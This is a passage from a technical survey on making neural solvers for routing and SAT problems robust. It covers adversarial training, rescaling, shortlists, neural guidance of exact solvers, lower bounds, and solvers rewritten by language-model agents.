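| Rotated group, 200 cities | 2.936 | 3.176 | 2.184 | 2.055 |
| TSPLIB | 8.9 | 8.4 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| TSPLIB without d493 | 7.0 | 8.3 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

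Training only on adversarial maps made POMO worse on every kind of artificial map, even with three networks. On TSPLIB, the adversarially trained POMO did worse than the ordinarily trained one on 25 of the 39 maps. Its better average comes from a single map, d493, where the ordinary POMO's tour was 83% longer than the optimum.

Training on both clean and adversarial maps carried over much better. It did almost as well as the collaborative method on TSPLIB, which suggests that the mixture of maps matters more there than the router. It mainly helped by removing some of the worst failures. The gap fell to 7.7% on d493, and from 12.48% to 0.28% on bier127. But it did not make POMO reliable on larger maps. With 574 or more cities, every gap was still above 10%, including for the collaborative method.

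*Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* also finds that a mixture carries over, here for networks that balance several goals. A *preference* sets how much each goal counts, for example 70% travel time and 30% fuel. The program attacks the original network once for each of about 100 preferences and keeps the resulting instances as a fixed pool, so it doesn't repeat the attacks during training. It then trains on equal shares of clean and adversarial instances. For every batch, it tries several slightly different preferences and trains on the one where the network currently does worst.

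On clustered maps of 100 cities with two kinds of travel cost, four networks were 0.7% to 1.4% behind a conventional solver before training on hard instances and at most 0.6% behind afterwards. On evenly spread maps of 200 cities, the two networks tested also improved, one from 2.21% to 1.54% and the other only from 2.29% to 2.17%. Some of the gain may come from the 200 extra rounds of training, which the comparison networks did not get. A fixed pool of hard instances also can't contain the weak points that appear during retraining, and the study didn't attack the retrained networks to look for them.

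None of these experiments tests a network against a different type of attack from the one it trained on. POMO's resistance to moved cities is therefore no evidence that it would resist other attacks, such as inserting five cities by the detour rule.

### Building regularities of good tours into the network

Other remedies need no attacker. They try to make unfamiliar instances look familiar, or to teach the network properties that good solutions share.

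*RsGCN* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses differences in map size. If 100 cities are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, a city's nearest neighbour is typically about 0.05 away. With 10,000 cities it is about 0.005 away, and each city has about 100 times as many others to exchange messages with. A network trained on small maps has never received such inputs. RsGCN therefore lets each city exchange messages only with a fixed number of its nearest neighbours, and enlarges each neighbourhood until its longer side has length 1. If a neighbourhood extends from 0.40 to 0.42 in one direction and from 0.70 to 0.71 in the other, the program multiplies all its distances by 50. The network's inputs are then similar whatever the size of the map.

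Huang and colleagues trained on a million maps with 20, 30, 50 or 100 cities, in only three passes. They report better tours than other neural solvers on evenly spread maps with up to 10,000 cities and on 78 TSPLIB maps. These tours come from the network together with a new local search based on 2-opt, so their length alone doesn't show how much the rescaling contributed. If every cluster on a map has more cities than a neighbourhood holds, and the clusters are far apart, no messages pass between them, and the local search has to find the connecting roads without help from the network.

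Liu and colleagues instead use a regularity they found in good tours, that the circle around most roads contains no other city. Their training method teaches existing networks to favour such roads when building a tour, and it adds no computation when the network solves new maps. The regularity holds at any size and for many kinds of map, so it is sensible to teach. But it only narrows the choice of roads. In the five-city example, the circle around B–C is empty too, although the shortest tour doesn't use that road.

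A third approach, for vehicle routing, predicts which customers belong on the same route. In *TRCM*, Jian, Wang and colleagues (2026) add such a predictor to POMO. For example, if a vehicle has already visited two customers, and the predicted probabilities that a third belongs on the same route as each of them are 0.8 and 0.6, the program adds their average, 0.7, to the third customer's score. They train the predictor on a million instances with good known routes.

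Training on hard instances brings small gains, and not in every test. With 100 customers, the gap to the reference solutions fell from 2.11% to 1.99%, or from 1.61% to 1.49% when the network also solved flipped and rotated copies of each instance. With 50 customers and the same use of copies, the gap rose from 0.58% to 0.77%. On a more varied set of 10,000 instances, routes were 0.24% shorter on average, with a larger benefit for clustered customers (0.32%) than for randomly placed ones (0.17%). Solving took between 1.4 and 3 times as long.

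Jian and colleagues also kept one map fixed and redistributed the order sizes among its customers in 500 ways. The total route length varied by 0.197 on average with TRCM, compared with 0.246 with POMO alone. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the best possible length also changes with the order sizes, so even a perfect solver's results would vary. They don't present the experiment as a test against an attack.

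### Shortlists and retraining on the spot

Fang, Weng and Ban (2025), in *ASAP*, observe that a network often ranks the best move second or third on unfamiliar instances. They tested this on packing boxes into a container, using a long tree search to estimate the best move. On datasets that differed from the training data, the best move was among the network's top three in more than 65% of cases. Restricting the tree search to the network's shortlist hardly reduced the search's performance. ASAP therefore uses one part of the network to propose a shortlist and another to choose from it.

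Fang and colleagues prove that drawing a shortlist first makes the best move more likely to be chosen, as long as the network gives that move a probability of more than $1/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of possible moves. If three moves have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the first is best, a single random draw picks it 60% of the time. Drawing two different moves and then choosing between them in proportion to their probabilities picks it about 66% of the time. The theorem compares only these two ways of drawing at random, and greedy decoding would pick the best move every time in this example. If the network ranks the wrong move first, a shortlist helps only if the part that chooses from it ranks the moves better.

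That is why ASAP retrains only the second part on new kinds of instance. This part can adapt quickly because it has only a few moves to choose from, and Fang and colleagues train it beforehand with a method designed so that a few updates are enough. They report improvements on packing, tours and vehicle routing. For tours, narrowing down the moves is easy even without a network, since the best tours nearly always go on to a nearby city. Retraining suits a company whose customers shift gradually, but it helps less with a single unusual map because it needs a supply of similar ones.

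A network can also adapt to a single instance while solving it. Zhou and colleagues tested this with DIMES on the 1,000 maps that mislead POMO. Retraining on each map reduced the gap from 19.29% to 12.12%, but the total time rose from 1.3 minutes to almost two and a half hours. Tree search without retraining left a gap of 0.19% and took two and a half minutes.

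## Can a network speed up an exact solver without losing its guarantee?

A network can safely make choices such as which variable an exact solver branches on and which value it tries first, because a bad choice slows the solver but doesn't make its answer wrong. Discarding a value or a road can make the solver miss the right answer, so the solver has to prove that each such step is safe. Solvers that do this keep their guarantee, but networks have so far saved little time on the strongest current solvers.

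A bad choice can still waste a lot of time. Suppose we add 20 pairs of new variables to the unsatisfiable three-variable formula from the first section, and require the two variables in each pair to differ. A simple backtracking solver that guesses the pairs first runs into the same contradiction for each of the $2^{20}$ combinations, about a million times. A clause-learning solver that starts with the same guesses learns a clause containing only $x_1$ from its first conflict, so it jumps back past all 20 guesses and finishes at the next conflict. Both solvers correctly report that the formula is unsatisfiable.

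### Choosing the next variable

Many clause-learning solvers choose the next variable by an *activity score*, which counts the conflicts a variable was involved in and gives recent ones more weight:

$$\text{activity}(x) = \sum_{i\,:\,x \text{ in conflict } i} \rho^{\,t-i}$$

Here $t$ is the number of conflicts so far and $\rho$ is a number below 1. In the solver MiniSat, $\rho$ is 0.95, so a conflict from 100 conflicts ago counts 0.6% as much as a new one. The solver branches on the unassigned variable with the highest score.

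NeuroCore, a simplified version of NeuroSAT, occasionally overwrites these scores. Selsam and Bjørner (2019), in *Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions*, trained it to predict which variables belong to an unsatisfiable core. Past competitions had only about a thousand unsatisfiable formulas, so Selsam and Bjørner split hard problems into smaller ones until a solver could refute them within a minute. They took the cores from the solver's proofs, which gave them 150,000 examples. The modified MiniSat runs the network once every 100 seconds, on the original clauses and as many learned clauses as fit, and replaces all activity scores with its predictions. The usual updates then resume, and the predictions fade within a fraction of a second.

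With NeuroCore, MiniSat solved 205 of the 400 formulas from the 2018 SAT Competition within 5,000 seconds, compared with 187 without it. Glucose solved 206, up from 186. But Glucose solved just as many when Selsam and Bjørner replaced the network's predictions with random scores, so the gain probably came from interrupting the search and sending it elsewhere. This would also explain why 16 of MiniSat's 18 additional formulas were satisfiable and so had no unsatisfiable core to predict.

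The predictions did help on 303 hard scheduling problems. Glucose with NeuroCore solved 20% more of them within an hour than plain Glucose, while Glucose with random scores solved 2.5% fewer. The training data included smaller pieces of these same problems, so the result is evidence that a network can help a company that solves similar problems every day, but little evidence that it would help with unfamiliar ones.

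### Setting first values and lasting weights

Running a network during the search requires fast hardware, so later methods run it once, before the search starts. NeuroBack, by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2021), predicts which value the solver should try first for each variable. They trained it on *backbone* variables, which have the same value in every satisfying assignment. In the formula

$$(x_1 \vee x_2)\wedge(x_1 \vee \neg x_2)\wedge(\neg x_1 \vee x_2)$$

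both variables belong to the backbone, because the only solution makes both true. Trying false first for either one leads to a conflict.

NeuroBack increased the number of formulas that Kissat solved from 193 to 203, out of 308 from the 2022 SAT Competition. The network took an average of 1.8 seconds per formula on an ordinary processor. The full set had 400 formulas, but the network could not run within its 10 GB memory limit on the other 92, so Kissat ran without it on those.

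Predicted first values can be overwritten as the search goes on. Tönshoff and Grohe (2025), in *Learning from Algorithm Feedback*, make the guidance last by giving each variable a weight $w(x)$ as well as a first value. The solver then branches on the variable with the highest value of

$$w(x)\cdot\text{score}(x)$$

where the score is the solver's own and keeps changing. One run of the network therefore influences every later choice, without replacing what the solver learns along the way.

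They trained the network by reinforcement learning, without labels. For each training formula, the program draws 40 sets of weights and first values, runs the solver with each, and raises the probability of the sets that needed fewer decisions. With 100 formulas per iteration and 2,000 iterations, this takes 8 million solver runs, so every training formula must be solvable in a fraction of a second. The test formulas were larger or harder. The table shows the average time in seconds on the hardest ones, including the network's running time of at most about 0.1 seconds. March is a look-ahead solver.

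| Formulas | Glucose | Glucose with network | March | March with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 3-SAT, 400 variables, satisfiable | 598 | 187 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Random 3-SAT, 400 variables, unsatisfiable | 1,896 | 1,113 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Three-colouring, 600 nodes, unsatisfiable | 194 | 155 | 314 | 197 |
| Breaking a cipher, 10 bits given | 162 | 65 | 467 | 169 |

The network made Glucose up to three times as fast. On unsatisfiable random formulas, though, the choice of conventional solver mattered far more, since March without a network was 40 times as fast as Glucose with one. On the cipher problems, Glucose with the network was the fastest of the four.

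Tönshoff and Grohe trained a separate network for each solver and each of the three families of formulas, and tested it on harder formulas from the same family. Their results are good evidence that guidance carries over to larger instances, but not that it carries over to other families.

### How much is left on a strong solver?

MiniSat and Glucose are older solvers that leave room for improvement. In *SAT-ACT*, Sun, Tao and colleagues (2026) built several learned methods into a recent solver, CaDiCaL 3.0.0. To train their own method, they stop the solver partway through its search, try up to 16 different next choices, and let the solver continue from each. The network learns to prefer one choice over another if only the first led to an answer, or if the first needed no more work on any of four measures and less on at least one. When the comparisons conflict, they leave the pair unranked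 in the training data.

The table shows the change in the number of conflicts compared with plain CaDiCaL on formulas with 40 to 200 variables. Two of the three families imitate features of industrial formulas.

| Method | NeuroSAT's type | Clustered | Popularity-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroCore, up to 5 calls | −38% | −6% | −22% |
| Weights by Tönshoff and Grohe, 1 call | −27% | −23% | −20% |
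| SAT-ACT, up to 5 calls | −42% | −21% | −44% |

These methods shorten the search but not the total time, because CaDiCaL often solves such formulas in milliseconds, while SAT-ACT's network calls take 69 to 101 milliseconds. With up to three calls, SAT-ACT reduced conflicts by 38%, 11% and 33% on the three families. On larger, harder formulas of 200 to 400 variables from those families, the same networks reduced conflicts by only 28%, 4% and 4%.

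Sun and colleagues trained another network on SAT Competition formulas from 2017 to 2022 and tested it on the 1,200 formulas from 2023 to 2025. CaDiCaL solved 773 with the network and 768 without, a difference that could easily come from ordinary variation between runs. The gain was 0 formulas in 2023, 2 in 2024 and 3 in 2025. On the 752 formulas that both versions solved, the network cut the total time by a useful 10%, even though each call to it took 8 to 10 seconds. Both versions ran with two settings changed from CaDiCaL's defaults. The guided version solved 256 of the 2025 formulas, while that year's competition winner solved 327 with the same time limit but on different hardware.

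In *Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers*, Eriksson, Poesia and colleagues (2026) used a network to predict an order for all variables, which sets the solver's initial activity scores. After training on random formulas with 20 to 40 variables, the network sometimes more than halved CaDiCaL's work on formulas with up to 200 variables, but the benefit faded quickly above that size. On the 2024 competition formulas, it made no significant difference to either CaDiCaL or MiniSat.

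They suspect that the solver's own updates soon overwrite the predicted order. But when they added the predicted order back at every restart, MiniSat did worse on the larger formulas. During a long search, the solver gathers a lot of information about which variables cause conflicts, and a prediction made before the search can interfere with its use of that information.

### Guiding the search for tours

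Exact solvers for the travelling salesman problem make similar choices. After branching on a road, for example, they must choose which of the two subproblems to search first. In the five-city example, the network wrongly gave the road B–C a score of 0.70. A solver that follows this score searches the tours containing B–C first and finds one of 56 km. It can't stop there, because the lower bound for the remaining tours is at most 50 km, the length of the shortest tour. It therefore searches those too and finds the 50 km tour, so the wrong score only adds work.

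As with SAT, the benefit depends on which solver the network assists. According to *Supplementary Materials to Graph Convolutional Branch and Bound* (2024), information from a network helped an exact tour solver even on smaller instances because that solver was less powerful than Concorde.

A network can also help with the lower bounds. The Held-Karp bound uses a *1-tree*, which is a tree connecting all the cities but one, plus two roads joining the remaining city to the tree. Every tour is a 1-tree, because removing one city from a tour leaves a path, which is a tree. The shortest 1-tree is therefore never longer than the shortest tour.

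To make this bound tighter, give each city $v$ a penalty $\theta_v$, positive or negative, and add it to the cost of every road at that city. A tour uses exactly two roads at each city, so its cost rises by exactly $2\sum_v\theta_v$. Subtracting that amount from the cost of the cheapest 1-tree $T$ gives a bound on the length $L$ of any tour:

$$L \;\ge\; \min_T\Big[c(T) + \sum_v \theta_v\,\big(\deg_T(v) - 2\big)\Big]$$

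Here $c(T)$ is the length of the 1-tree and $\deg_T(v)$ is the number of its roads at city $v$. The inequality holds for every choice of penalties.

In the earlier square with 1 km sides and a fifth city at its centre, 0.707 km from each corner, the shortest tour is 4.414 km long. To bound it, we set one corner aside and give only the centre a penalty, $t$. With $t=0$, the shortest tree joins the other three corners to the centre, and the corner set aside adds a road to the centre and a side. The bound is $4 \times 0.707 + 1 = 3.828$ km. With $t=0.293$, every road to the centre counts as 1 km, the same as a side, so the shortest 1-tree is 5 km long. Subtracting $2 \times 0.293$ gives a bound of 4.414 km, which equals the tour's length and so proves that the tour is optimal.

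| Penalty on the centre | Roads at the centre in the cheapest 1-tree | Lower bound (km) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4 | 2.828 |
| 0 | 4 | 3.828 |
| 0.293 | 2 (tied with others) | 4.414 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.707 |

All four bounds are true, so a badly chosen penalty makes the bound weaker but never false.

The usual method adjusts the penalties step by step, raising them at cities with more than two roads and lowering them at cities with only one. *Learning Lagrangian Multipliers for the Travelling Salesman Problem* (2023) uses a network to predict the penalties, which saves some of these steps. The bound changes with $\theta_v$ at a rate of $\deg_T(v)-2$, so training can raise the bound directly. In one example with a shortest tour of 62, penalties raised the bound from 50 to 59.

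Even if a network predicted the best possible penalties, they would only give the same bound as the linear program with all the cuts that require at least two roads out of each group of cities. On Hougardy and Zhong's hardest maps, that bound is about three quarters of the shortest tour's length, so the solver would still need branching and other cuts to close the gap.

### When a prediction removes options

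Deleting roads with low scores would shrink the problem much more, but it is unsafe. Suppose a program deletes the road B–E from the five-city map because its score is only 0.60. Concorde would then correctly prove that the shortest tour on the remaining roads is 58.9 km long. That tour is 18% longer than the shortest one on the original map, and the proof doesn't cover that map.

The lower bound can make such deletions safe. To test a road, the solver forces it into the 1-tree and recomputes the bound. On the square with the centre city and a penalty of 0.293, forcing in a diagonal raises the bound to 4.828 km. The solver can delete that road because it already knows a tour of 4.414 km. With a penalty of 0, the same test on the diagonal from the corner set aside gives only 4.243 km, so the solver must keep it. A worse prediction of the penalty leads to fewer deletions, but it never makes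 the solver delete a road that the shortest tour needs.

Fixing a variable in a formula carries the same risk. If a network predicts that $x_1$ is false in the three-clause formula above and the program fixes that value, the remaining clauses require $x_2$ to be both true and false. The program would then report "unsatisfiable", although setting both variables to true satisfies the formula. If the solver treats the prediction as a first guess instead, it reaches one conflict, learns the clause $(x_1)$ and finds the solution. Proof logging would also expose the error, because the proof checker would reject the unproved clause $(\neg x_1)$.

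A solver can prove a formula unsatisfiable without using all its clauses, because any unsatisfiable subset of them, called a core, is enough. An assignment that satisfies only some of the clauses, however, may violate the others. Selsam and Bjørner used a network to predict cores in artificial graph-colouring problems where the cores were very small. They gave a solver only the clauses that the network ranked most likely to be in the core, and doubled the number until the core was included. The speedups were almost arbitrarily large. They point out that real problems rarely have such small cores, and that predicting cores for many kinds of problem is much harder.

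### Guided heuristics for large maps

Networks can guide heuristics more freely than exact solvers because heuristics don't guarantee an optimal answer. UNiCS, by Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), uses a network's road scores in two stages. First, LKH improves a tour, using the scores to help select which roads to consider. Then a genetic algorithm called EAX combines pairs of tours, using the scores to help choose which roads to exchange. The scoring network was trained only on maps of 500 to 1,000 evenly spread cities.

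On 32 benchmark maps with 10,000 to 40,000 cities, UNiCS's tours after two hours were on average 0.0027% longer than the best known ones. This gap was 0.0031% for EAX alone and 0.0169% for LKH. The network added very little at this size, since EAX with the network but without the LKH stage had a gap of 0.0030%. The network helped more on a map of 71,009 cities, where it cut EAX's gap from 0.728% to 0.312%, and the full UNiCS reached 0.079%. These results are far better than those of networks that build their own tours on FrontierCO's large maps, because UNiCS relies mainly on a strong conventional search.

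Like other heuristics, UNiCS gives no lower bound. But an exact solver can safely start from a tour from any source, and a shorter starting tour lets it drop more subproblems.

### Robustness means running time

When a network only decides the order in which an exact solver does its work, a misleading instance can't cause a wrong answer, but it can slow the solver down, perhaps beyond the time limit. The experiments with NeuroCore, NeuroBack and SAT-ACT measure the effect on speed using fixed collections of formulas. They don't search for the changes to a formula that would slow the guided solver most, so they don't measure its worst case.

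Such a search would be simpler than the attack on NeuroSAT in one way, because the solver proves its own answer after any change, so a tester wouldn't need sound perturbations. The tester would measure damage as the guided solver's running time divided by the unguided solver's. Running time has no useful gradient, but Lu and colleagues' search for harmful edits doesn't need one. The tester would also have to run both solvers with many random seeds, since the worst of many runs looks bad even without an attack.

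A user can limit the slowdown from bad predictions by running the guided and unguided solvers side by side and stopping both when one finishes. If the guided solver would take three hours and the unguided one ten minutes, this takes 20 minutes of computation. However bad the predictions are, the total is never more than about twice that of the faster solver. The networks' inability to tell some formulas apart also does little harm here, because the solver follows its own rules if all variables get the same weight.

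### Solvers written by language models

Language models can also improve a solver's rules by changing its code once, which avoids running a network on every formula. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes SATLUTION, a system in which language-model agents plan and write changes to entire SAT solvers, up to tens of thousands of lines of code. The agents started from five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition and received benchmark results only on that year's formulas. Several of the resulting solvers did better than the winners of the 2025 competition. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) also uses language models to find new rules for a SAT solver.

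SATLUTION's result is much stronger than the gains from learned guidance on competition formulas. SAT-ACT helped CaDiCaL solve three more formulas from 2025 than it did alone, while SATLUTION's solvers beat the best entries of that year. The finished solver also runs as ordinary code, so it spends no time or memory on a network.

But agents that edit the whole program can break the parts that must be correct, such as unit propagation or conflict analysis. SATLUTION strictly checks each new version for correctness. Tests can miss rare errors, so a user still needs a checked proof for every "unsatisfiable" answer, as with any other solver.
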